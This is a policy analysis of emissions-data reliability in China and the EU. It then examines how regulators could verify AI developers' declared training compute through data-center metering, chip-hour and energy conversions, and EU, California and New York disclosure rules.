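Problems with coal statistics continued after the third census. Myllyvirta (2023), in *Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022*, compared an official 3.3 percent rise in coal consumption with figures from the main coal-burning industries. Coal power grew by 0.7 percent, steel output fell by 2 percent and cement output by 11 percent. The official coal figure implied that emissions rose by 1.3 percent, while other data pointed to a 1 percent fall.

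### How much carbon is in Chinese coal

Researchers also disagreed about the emission factor for coal, so correct tonnages alone would not have settled the total. Liu and colleagues used measurements from 4,243 coal mines and a separate set of 602 coal samples. They concluded that the factor for Chinese coal was 40 percent below the IPCC's default and that China's emissions in 2013 were 14 percent below a widely used international estimate.

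Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate?*, objected that the IPCC guidelines give separate defaults for different types of coal, not a single one. Liu and colleagues had compared a mixture of Chinese coals with coking coal, the type with the highest default. The last column of the table gives each factor, which is the product of the first three columns divided by 1,000.

| Coal | Heat content (GJ per tonne) | Carbon (kg per GJ) | Share of carbon burned | Factor (tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal) |
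|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC default, coking coal | 28.2 | 25.8 | 98% | 0.713 |
| IPCC default, ordinary steam coal | 25.8 | 25.8 | 98% | 0.652 |
| Liu and colleagues, 602 samples | 20.6 | 26.3 | 92% | 0.499 |

Even compared with the default for coking coal, the measured factor is only 30 percent lower. The figure of 40 percent probably came from the reverse comparison, since that default is 43 percent higher than the measured factor. Compared with the default for ordinary steam coal, the measured factor is 23 percent lower. Most of the difference comes from heat content, which is lower in Chinese coal because it contains a lot of ash.

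Teng and Zhu calculated that China's official inventory for 2005 used an average emission factor of 0.533 for coal, rather than applying the coking coal default to all of it. They also found that the inventory included emissions from lime, steel and waste that Liu and colleagues had left out. When both covered the same sources, Liu and colleagues' estimate was 7.6 percent below the official inventory, not 12 percent as they had reported.

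Zhu worked at a research institute under the government commission responsible for that inventory, so Teng and Zhu had a stake in the dispute. But their objection to the coking coal comparison is correct when checked against the IPCC's own values. The measurements still show that applying a generic international factor to Chinese coal can produce a large error.

### Coal tests and the carbon market

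China's national carbon market began trading in July 2021. It initially covered 2,162 companies in power generation, which emitted about 4.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to China Daily. Power stations had the smallest mismatch in the national coal statistics, and a few large plants are much easier to monitor than thousands of workshops. The market also gave power station operators a financial reason to report less carbon.

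Operators had to collect coal samples every month and have them tested for carbon. Those that didn't had to use a default of 33.56 kg of carbon per gigajoule, 28 percent above the average that Liu and colleagues had measured. A hypothetical plant that burns 1 million tonnes of coal with a heat content of 20 GJ per tonne illustrates the effect.

| Carbon content used | Carbon (kg per GJ) | Reported emissions (Mt CO2) |
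|---|---|---|
| Test result equal to the measured average | 26.3 | 1.93 |
| Default before June 2022 | 33.56 | 2.46 |
| Default from June 2022 | 30.85 | 2.26 |

A high default encourages operators to test their coal. But an operator who had already missed the tests could reduce the plant's reported emissions by more than 500,000 tonnes by inventing results. S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022) attributes the falsification cases to this default. The analysis comes from SinoCarbon, a consultancy that the environment ministry had accused of poor verification. SinoCarbon therefore had an interest in blaming the rules, but the incentive it describes was real.

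From October to December 2021, the ministry sent 31 inspection teams around the country to sample coal and check companies' records, Dialogue Earth reports. In March 2022, the ministry named four firms. S&P Global (2022) lists the accusations:

- Zhongtan Nengtou, a consultancy, had forged coal tests and advised power companies to prepare fake samples for months when they had kept no coal. It had also misreported how much coal some plants burned. Its contracts promised to turn clients' losses on emission allowances into profits.
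- Liaoning Dongmei, a laboratory, had put false dates on carbon tests, so that coal submitted in one batch appeared to have been sampled and tested month by month.
- SinoCarbon had submitted verification reports signed by people who had not done the work, and had ignored obvious errors and faked tests.
- Qingdao Xinuo had mostly walked around the plants and taken photographs. It claimed to have checked original coal records that did not exist.

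SinoCarbon blamed pandemic restrictions and said companies had deceived it with false documents. The other three did not respond to S&P Global's questions. Carbon Pulse's *China's environmental regulator rejects company plea over emission data fraud accusations* reports that one of the four later complained that the government had exaggerated, but the ministry rejected the complaint.

These cases involved the people who prepared reports, tested coal and verified the results. The European system also relies on outside verifiers, but they add little if they accept whatever the laboratory or consultant supplies.

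The national coal statistics would not have exposed the faked carbon tests. A false test lowers the emission factor but leaves the tonnage unchanged, so the plant's reported coal use would still match the fuel supplied to it. To find the error, someone else would have to retest a stored sample. However, delivery records or the plant's electricity output could have contradicted the false figures for coal burned.

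The cases also do not show how many tonnes of CO2 were missing. In the table, an operator who invents a result of 26.3 reports the correct total, while an honest operator who uses the old default overstates the plant's emissions by more than a quarter. The forged report is still worthless as evidence, because an inspector cannot know that the invented number is right. A compute treaty that assigned a high utilization rate to developers without measurements would give them the same incentive to invent some.

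### Stricter checks since 2022

The ministry cut the default by 8.1 percent in June 2022, which made faking tests less rewarding. CGTN (2023) reports that in August 2023, China's highest court and its top prosecutors' office issued a legal interpretation to make falsifying carbon data a crime.

Under the ministry's rules for 2023 to 2025, power companies also had to upload supporting documents within 40 days of the end of each month. The Chongqing environment bureau's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, a notice on the 2024 checks, describes how these filings were reviewed in one large municipality. Chongqing's 32 power companies first reviewed their own data. District officials then checked the form of each filing, municipal specialists examined the technical content, and the ministry made spot checks.

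The specialists found 286 problems during the year and sent filings back 203 times, including 14 times each for two companies. Usually the documents were incomplete or did not support the reported numbers. An earlier notice by the bureau, *关于2024年1—2月纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, reports 75 problems for January and February, or 1.2 for each monthly filing. The rate fell to about 0.7 over the next ten months. District officials had found only one problem in those two months, which suggests that checking the form of a filing catches little.

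Companies may have become better at documenting their figures, though the specialists may also have become more lenient. Monthly checks make it harder to fabricate a year's worth of coal tests afterwards, because January's paperwork is due by mid-March. They are less effective against an operator who forges a consistent set of documents each month.

China submitted its first biennial transparency report, *中华人民共和国气候变化第一次双年透明度报告* (2024), which includes a national inventory, to the UN climate convention in December 2024. Countries must submit these reports every two years, so the next is due by the end of 2026. China's earlier inventories were less frequent, but researchers must still estimate emissions for the most recent years themselves.

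### When errors cancel

*A Comparative Analysis of China's Anthropogenic CO₂ Emissions (2000–2023)*, a 2025 preprint by Yang, Wu and colleagues, compares six inventories compiled by different research groups and agencies. For 2023, the available estimates averaged 12.03 billion tonnes and ranged from 11.35 to 12.98 billion. Yang and colleagues put the uncertainty at no more than 5 percent for the national total and about 10 to 50 percent for provincial totals. These percentages are one standard deviation, a measure of how far the estimates typically lie from their average.

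Much of the difference in provincial figures comes from how the inventories distribute emissions across a map. ODIAC, one of the inventories, uses the brightness of lights at night to place emissions that it can't assign to a known power station. It puts Guangdong, a rich coastal province, at 663 Mt a year, while the other five inventories average 433 Mt. Since ODIAC starts from a fixed national total, if its figure for Guangdong is too high, its figures for other places must be too low.

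| Province | Inventory A (Mt) | Inventory B (Mt) | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal | 600 | 450 | +33% |
| Inland | 300 | 400 | −25% |
| Northern | 500 | 560 | −11% |
| Country | 1,400 | 1,410 | −1% |

Errors can also cancel without a fixed total, provided that they are not all in the same direction. For n provinces of equal size, each with a standard deviation of s percent, the standard deviation of the total is

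s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n),

where r is the correlation between the errors in any two provinces. With 30 provinces and an uncertainty of 25 percent in each, the national uncertainty is 4.6 percent if the errors are unrelated. A correlation of only 0.2 raises it to 12 percent. If all the provinces make the same error, it stays at 25 percent, however many provinces there are.

The gigatonne gap arose because the errors were related, so adding more provinces could not average them out. Unrecorded mines always lowered the national figure, double counting always raised the provincial sum, and local leaders across the country had the same reason to exaggerate growth.

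iGDP's *Behind the Data* (2024) found that all the emissions databases it examined relied directly or indirectly on China's official energy statistics. If those statistics omit a mine, every inventory built on them is likely to omit it too. The error in the national total could therefore be larger than the 5 percent spread between inventories.

Differences can also cancel between fuels. For 2013, Hong and colleagues found that national and provincial energy use differed by the equivalent of only 62 Mt of standard coal, or 1.5 percent. For coal alone, the difference was 194 Mt, so differences in other fuels must have offset at least 132 Mt of it. As with the EU's fuel tolerance, emissions could therefore differ even when the energy totals matched.

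Provincial data can still contain a gap as large as the original one. Yang and colleagues found two series for Shanxi, a major coal province, in the same Chinese database that differed by 167 Mt in 2008 and by 1,168 Mt in 2021. They recommend the series that adds up emissions by sector, partly because its provincial figures match the national total to within 10 Mt a year on average. That match is suspiciously close for a period in which the official provincial and national statistics often differed by hundreds of Mt. The compilers may have adjusted the provincial figures to fit the national total.

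Enforcing a limit on individual training runs would require accurate figures for each site. In a country with 1 million AI chips, declarations could match the national total to within 5 percent and still leave 50,000 chips unexplained, five times the 10,000 used for the training run in the earlier example.

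## Metering data centers and converting the readings into compute

Data centers already have most of the meters that a compute account would need. Operators measure electricity where it enters the site, and usually again on its way to the servers. To convert kilowatt-hours into the operations that a cap on training compute would limit, an inspector also needs to know which chips were running and how efficiently they worked. At a large site, a small percentage error in either can amount to as much compute as a whole training run.

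### What operators report in the European Union

EU data centers have had to report their energy use since 2024, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The requirement applies to data centers whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). If an AI chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kW, about 385 chips reach that threshold. A developer would have to split a 10,000-chip run across at least 27 sites to keep each one below it.

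By 15 May each year, operators report figures for the previous calendar year to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. They report the total energy entering the site and, separately, the energy used by the computing equipment. They usually measure the latter at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that feed the servers. The ratio of the two is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

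PUE = total energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment.

At a PUE of 1.2, cooling, power conversion and lighting add 20 percent to the computing equipment's energy use. Operators must keep records of their measurement points and devices for at least 10 years, which would help anyone checking an old reading.

One field in the database comes closer to measuring compute. For this field, operators add up their servers' performance on a standard efficiency test, but the test suits ordinary processors better than AI chips. Uptime Institute (2025), a data-center advisory company, recommended that operators state which performance metric they use, because their tenants may use different metrics for ordinary servers and AI servers. A national sum of figures in different metrics would have no clear meaning.

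Uptime Institute also said that requiring operators to collect server data from tenants was unworkable. In a colocation data center, the operator provides space, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. The operator can read the meters without knowing which chips the customers have installed. This separation could be useful for a compute treaty, because a tenant who wanted to hide a training run would also need the operator to falsify the meter readings.

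The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. The public sees only national and EU totals and averages, so outside researchers cannot compare a developer's declaration with its data center's electricity use.

Even an official with access to every report would struggle to find a single training run in an annual figure. The run on 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours uses about 13 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at 1.3 kW per chip. A site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) all year at a PUE of 1.2 uses 730 GWh for computing, so the run is less than 2 percent of the site's annual figure. If the run took place in January, the operator would not have to report the energy it used until May of the following year.

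### Who reported, and how well

The first reports covered 2023. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY wrote with two research institutes, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers had reported. The last column of the table divides each country's reported energy by its number of reporting sites.

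| Country | Estimated sites | Reporting sites | Share | Energy reported (GWh) | Average per reporting site (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 4,609 | 14 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 2,417 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 575 | 7 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 1,412 | 78 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 636 | 91 |
| Other 22 countries | 1,061 | 192 | 18% | 4,440 | 23 |
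| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 14,088 | 18 |

The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because about 100 of the reporting sites were below the EU threshold and nobody knows how many of the estimated 2,199 data centers were above it. That estimate comes partly from a directory that operators join voluntarily, because no government could supply a full count of the data centers in its country.

Some operators filed late or had trouble uploading their data, and colocation operators often lacked their tenants' figures. Operators also faced little pressure to report. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for not reporting.

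About 77 percent of the reporting sites passed the assessment's plausibility checks. In Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute says some sites reported more energy for computing than for the whole building.

The published totals also contain inconsistencies. The Greek sites reported 36.9 GWh at an average PUE of 1.63, which leaves about 22.6 GWh for computing. But their 1.78 MW of installed computing equipment would use only 15.6 GWh running at full nominal power all year, probably because two of the six sites reported their energy use but not their installed power. For the whole EU, the assessment gives an average of 17,075 kW of installed computing power per site, but its total of 3,739 MW works out to about 5,000 kW per site. A few entries in the wrong unit could cause a gap that large.

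The second round, covering 2024, had problems too. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised it. The Netherlands published its figures first and more openly than any other member state, which made the remaining errors easier to see.

On 21 September 2026, the Commission proposed an electronic label for data centers above 500 kW. The label will rate energy efficiency, water efficiency and the use of low-emission energy, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to Eunews' *The EU has set out a plan to limit the environmental impact* (2026). A consultation on minimum performance standards runs until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). The label would not show how much computing a site did. Because it is public,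 it gives operators a commercial reason to report, and perhaps also to make their figures look better than they are.

Figures for American data centers are harder to assemble. The federal Energy Information Administration has run pilot surveys of data centers, but its regular statistics on electricity sales count most of them as commercial customers, along with offices and shops. A utility can read a large building's meter without knowing what the building is for, so American researchers have to rely heavily on models of how many servers exist and how much power each one draws.

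### Why the reported total is so far below the estimate

Eunews reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates EU data centers used around 68 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. Operators reported 14.1 TWh for 2023. The reconciliation identity used for emissions can help explain the gap, although most of the adjustments here are rough.

The years differ, so the first adjustment is for timing. The IEA expects consumption to reach 114 TWh by 2030, which implies growth of about 9 percent a year. If consumption grew at that rate from 2023 to 2024, the estimate for 2023 would be 62.4 TWh.

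The largest adjustment is for sites that did not report. One way to estimate their consumption is to assume each uses as much as the average reporting site in the EU. Another is to assign each site its country's average, or the EU average in the six countries with no usable reports.

| | Same average across the EU (TWh) | Separate average for each country (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA estimate, adjusted to 2023 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
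| Reported | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Estimated for sites that did not report | 26.1 | 37.7 |
| Left over | 22.2 | 10.6 |

The choice of average changes the remainder by more than 11 TWh, almost as much as operators reported in total. Ireland and Sweden account for most of this difference. Their reporting sites are very large, so the country method assigns 17 TWh to the 201 Irish and Swedish sites that did not report. Sweden's average comes from only seven sites, and the missing ones could easily be much smaller. Irish data centers used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office.

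Small server rooms probably explain some of the remainder, because they fall below the threshold and many would be missing from a directory of data centers. The reported total includes fuel burned on site as well as electricity, which makes the remainder smaller. Errors in the database or in the IEA's model could make it larger or smaller.

The comparison is good evidence that the EU database is far from complete. The comparison can't be used to find a particular missing site, because the estimate for sites that did not report is larger than the total for those that did. Until governments have full lists of their data centers, better meters at the reporting sites would barely reduce the gap.

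### Metering as one of four checks

Baker and colleagues approach the problem from the level of a single cluster, a group of AI chips that work together. They want to compare its total compute with the compute that its declared uses explain. Their proposals are for AI development and deployment on thousands of chips over several months, and they divide verification into four subgoals:

- Developers produced their models and outputs in the way they declared.
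- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
- The declared uses account for all the computing at known AI data centers.
- Nobody has hidden data centers, or scattered chips in numbers large enough for a violation.

Comparing total and declared compute helps inspectors account for known data centers, but it can't reveal undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to look for those through chip counts or intelligence gathering.

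The comparison also depends on a separate check that the declared work happened. Otherwise, a developer could invent a harmless training run to explain the electricity that a forbidden one used. A legal duty to declare training compute would not prevent this, because a developer can overstate a run as well as understate it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides can physically secure. They note that a developer might still design code and data to fool the partial rerun.

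Power meters and other sensors outside the chips are practical because inspectors could add them to existing data centers. The meters that operators now use for billing and energy reports would not be enough by themselves, because an operator who controls a meter can adjust it or run a cable around it. Baker and colleagues therefore also call for tamper-proof server enclosures and for sensors designed or selected for the purpose.

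They give three options for comparing a cluster's total compute with its declared uses.

### Option A: counting chip-hours

Option A converts the developer's declaration into the chip time it should have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU).

MFU is again the useful share of a chip's peak speed. The inspector compares the result with the available chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. The inspector uses the meter here to confirm how many chips were running and when.

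Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and declares 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. If the inspector assumes an MFU of 40 percent, the declaration accounts for

1.44 × 10^25 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.4) = 10 million chip-hours,

and nothing is missing. But if the developer's engineers actually reached 50 percent, the declared run took only 8 million chip-hours. The other 2 million could have gone into a secret run of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

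To rule this out, the inspector has to assume the highest MFU achievable with that model on that cluster. An honest developer with mediocre software then fails the test. If the inspector assumes 50 percent and the developer achieved only 40, the declared work accounts for 8 million chip-hours and leaves 2 million unexplained. The inspector can't tell from these figures whether the developer's code was slow or the 2 million chip-hours went to undeclared work.

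Hardware faults cause a similar problem. Chips that stood idle for a week while engineers repaired the network add chip-hours to the total but no operations to the declaration. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so an inspector could subtract the idle time from the available chip-hours if a trusted meter confirmed it. A developer would find it harder to explain slow code this way, because the chips may draw nearly full power while doing less useful work.

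MFU excludes repeated calculations, so if a developer declares all the operations its chips performed, the formula will account for too many chip-hours. With the repeated forward pass described earlier, the developer would get credit for a third more chip time than the run needed.

### Option B: converting energy into operations

Option B starts from the electricity and estimates how many operations it could have paid for:

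operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt.

Integrating power over time gives energy in joules. The paper writes the efficiency as operations "per Watt", common shorthand in the chip industry for operations per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals operations per joule. If the unit were literally operations per watt, multiplying it by power would already give operations, and integrating over time would give the wrong unit.

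For the run above, a chip at 40 percent MFU performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 1,300 watts with its share of the server. Its efficiency is therefore

4 × 10^14 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 3.08 × 10^11 operations per joule.

The run used 13 GWh, or 4.68 × 10^13 joules, and multiplying this by the FLOP per joule again gives 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. This agreement is expected because both calculations use the same peak speed and MFU. Matching answers from Options A and B would therefore help an inspector check the meter reading and the chip count, but not utilization.

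The inspector needs an upper limit on how much compute the electricity could have powered, so the assumed efficiency must again be the highest plausible one for the number format used. The inspector should also subtract electricity for storage and network equipment sparingly, because a hidden run could have used some of the electricity attributed to that equipment.

Honest operators can fail this check because idle chips still draw power. Suppose the developer's 10,000 chips sit idle for 500 hours after the run and draw a quarter of their working power. They use another 1.6 GWh, which the formula converts into 1.8 × 10^24 operations that never took place. An old cooling fan or an inefficient power supply inside the server has the same effect on a smaller scale. A lower efficiency setting for idle periods would be fairer to the operator, but the inspector would first have to confirm that the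 chips were idle.

### Option C: matching the pattern of a workload

Option C compares patterns as well as totals. A training run produces a recognizable pattern in physical measurements such as power. Chips typically draw more power while they calculate and less while they wait to exchange results, and the cycle repeats with every training step. An inspector could predict the pattern that a declared workload should produce on a particular cluster and compare it with the sensor record.

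This could catch some violations that barely change the daily energy total. For example, if a developer ran a second model while the first one waited for data, the regular dips in power would become shallower. Slowing the declared run to hide the extra work would lengthen the interval between dips.

The prediction has to assume an efficient version of the declared workload, so that extra time or power counts as a mismatch. The permitted deviation must also be small, because a wide one would let a hidden workload pass as noise. But in real training runs, chips fail and restart, engineers change the software partway through, and hot weather can change how fast the processors run. An honest operator could therefore fail the check because the inspector's model was built for an earlier version of the software.

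A matching pattern has limited value as proof. Two runs of the same model on different data would probably produce almost identical power readings, so the readings could not show which data the developer used. Someone could also write code to imitate the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's physical signature as an open research problem, so nobody can yet say how small the permitted deviation could be without failing many honest operators.

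### How many chips 100 megawatts can run

All three options need to know what hardware is in the building. A meter can provide a rough check on a declared number of chips. Take a site that draws a steady 100 MW, with total power 1.2 times computing power and 1.3 kW per chip, including each chip's share of its server. It can run

100,000 kW ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 64,100 chips.

The next table shows how the answer changes if one of the three inputs is off by 10 percent.

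| Input | 10% higher | 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Site power (100 MW) | 70,500 chips (+10%) | 57,700 chips (−10%) |
| PUE (1.2) | 58,300 chips (−9%) | 71,200 chips (+11%) |
| Power per chip (1.3 kW) | 58,300 chips (−9%) | 71,200 chips (+11%) |

Errors in all three could lower the result to 47,700 chips or raise it to 87,100. An inspector looking for undeclared chips at the site would have to use the higher number, even though an honest operator might have 20,000 fewer.

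The 100 MW has to come from a meter, because a site's rated capacity can be much higher than the power it uses. The EU totals imply that computing equipment drew about 32 percent of its nominal power on average, though some sites may be missing from one of the two totals. AI training clusters probably run closer to full power, but a half-empty building can have the same rated capacity as a full one.

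A PUE of 1.2 is realistic for a site of this size. The European Commission's assessment found an average of 1.21 for data centers above 10 MW. Published national averages for data centers that large run from 1.14 in Ireland to 1.38 in Italy, which would change the estimate to 67,500 or 55,700 chips. An inspector can avoid assuming a PUE by measuring at the uninterruptible power supplies, where the reading excludes cooling.

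The 1.3 kW per chip fits Nvidia's H100. Nvidia specifies a maximum power of 10.2 kW for a server with eight of these chips, or 1.28 kW per chip. But a server doing ordinary work usually draws less than that. At 1.1 kW per chip, the same meter reading would correspond to almost 75,800 chips.

The figure is too low for newer hardware. Nvidia's server with eight B200 chips, the generation after the H100, draws up to about 14.3 kW, or 1.79 kW per chip, so the site could run only 46,600 chips. But each B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which means that fewer chips can do more work in total.

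| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with server share | 1.3 kW | 1.79 kW |
| Chips at 100 MW and a PUE of 1.2 | 64,100 | 46,600 |
| Training compute per day at 40% MFU | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

An inspector who assumed H100s at a site full of B200s would overestimate the number of chips by more than a third and still underestimate the compute by about 40 percent. Both errors are larger than the 10 percent errors above, and a better power meter would not reduce them. Someone has to identify the chips, for example by opening a random sample of servers and checking their contents against the operator's hardware list.

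Even if the conversion assumes the right chips, a small percentage error is a lot of compute at this scale. The H100 site could reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP in four and a half days. Over 90 days it could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so with a tolerance of 5 percent, one undeclared run of almost 10^25 FLOP could go undetected.

Shorter reporting periods help only if the inspector also keeps a running total. A developer who hid a run inside the daily tolerance would pass each day's check but leave a gap of nearly 5 percent, in the same direction, every day for three months. The inventory compilers' rule of investigating even small differences that keep the same sign would flag this pattern. It would also flag an honest operator whose code always ran a little slower than the inspector assumed, so the inspector would need to measure the operator's real utilization before concluding that anything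 was hidden.

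## Developers' declarations of training compute

An inspector can compare a data center's power use with its declared workloads only if developers declare them. The European Union requires developers to record how much compute they used to train a model, and developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission. California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their AI laws cover, but those laws include no provision for reporting the figure. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't include one either.

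### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to be among the most advanced and to pose "systemic risk". Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission estimates that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros.

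A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should estimate the total before the main training run starts, because it has to reserve the chips by then anyway. If the estimate is below 10^25, the provider should keep tracking its compute in case the total passes the threshold. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it.

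Notification is much faster than emissions reporting. A developer could report a 1,000-hour run in a notification before it begins, while the electricity it used would not reach the EU's data-center database until the following May. But the notified figure may be a forecast, and a run can stop early or continue longer than planned. The final amount belongs in the model's technical documentation, which the provider must keep up to date.

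A provider can argue in its notification that the model is not one of the most advanced, despite its training compute. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and, since 2 August 2026, can also impose a fine. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

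The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Documentation for smaller models

The duty to document compute covers many more models. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Annex XI of the Act, available online in *AI Act Documents*, requires the model's technical documentation to include training compute, training time and energy consumption. The provider must show this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request.

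An official could use a metered energy figure to check the compute figure. But a provider that doesn't know the model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources. If the provider left out a fifth of its compute, the energy estimate would also be a fifth too low, and the two figures would still match.

Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models with systemic risk are not exempt, and their providers must also notify the Commission.

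Both duties depend on where a company offers its model, so the training it declares may have run on chips outside the EU. A developer that uses a model only for its own research generally has nothing to declare, even if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. A cap on training would also have to cover such models.

### What the United States requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release a model, and the largest companies must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither document has to state training compute. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and does not appear to require a compute figure either. Outsiders can infer that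 a company covered by these laws has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations, but they can't tell whether the total was 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times that.

A 2023 federal executive order went further. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the Commission's research centre, the order required companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

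On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four commitments: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. None mentions compute, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

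| Measure | Models covered | Must the developer state training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, to the European Commission |
| EU technical documentation | Usually above 10^23 FLOP, except some open-source models | Yes, to authorities on request |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Above 10^26 operations | Apparently not |
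| White House accord (voluntary) | The signatories' frontier models | No |

### What a provider has to count

Whether a model is above the EU threshold can depend on which work counts as training. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but it makes several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Included? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
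| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights (learned parameters) went into the final model | Yes |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
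| Failed experiments and research into better methods | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

A provider that estimates compute from its hardware has to use model FLOPs utilization (MFU), not hardware utilization, because repeated calculations do not count. The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of number format, such as 8-bit or 16-bit.

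These rules are for classifying one model at a time, and the totals they produce cannot simply be added. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a private dataset and then trains two models on it. Both models' totals include that compute, so adding the totals counts it twice. Failed experiments appear in neither total, although they ran on the same chips. A national compute account would need separate entries for shared data and for each excluded activity.

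The exception for public synthetic data also creates an odd incentive, because a developer slightly above the threshold could apparently get below it by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. The Commission makes the exception because a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public material.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data whenever other developers could reuse the data, even if it isn't public. They don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. Their rule would remove the odd incentive and the double counting, but it is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

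### Estimating from hardware or from architecture

A provider can estimate training compute from its hardware use by multiplying chip time, peak speed and model FLOP utilization (MFU). In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 H100-hours, and the Commission assumed 50 percent utilization to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35 percent, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues report that utilization usually ranges from 20 to 60 percent, so assuming a value can make the estimate badly wrong even if the chip-hours are exact.

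The alternative is to count the operations that the model's architecture requires. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Hence

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The shortcut formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for any one token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP if all parameters are counted, well above the EU threshold, but 3.6 × 10^24 if only the active ones are, well below it.

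Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. The Commission's estimation guidance does not mention mixture-of-experts models, but it limits the shortcut to dense models. For other models, its method is to multiply the number of passes by the operations actually performed in each, which also leaves out inactive parameters.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the parameters. The Commission's guidance doesn't mention this technique either. Updating the parameters clearly counts under its general rule, and generating the answers presumably does too, since the training requires them. Erben and colleagues would include both.

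Answers can account for most of the compute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and trains on 2 trillion of them, the writing takes

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

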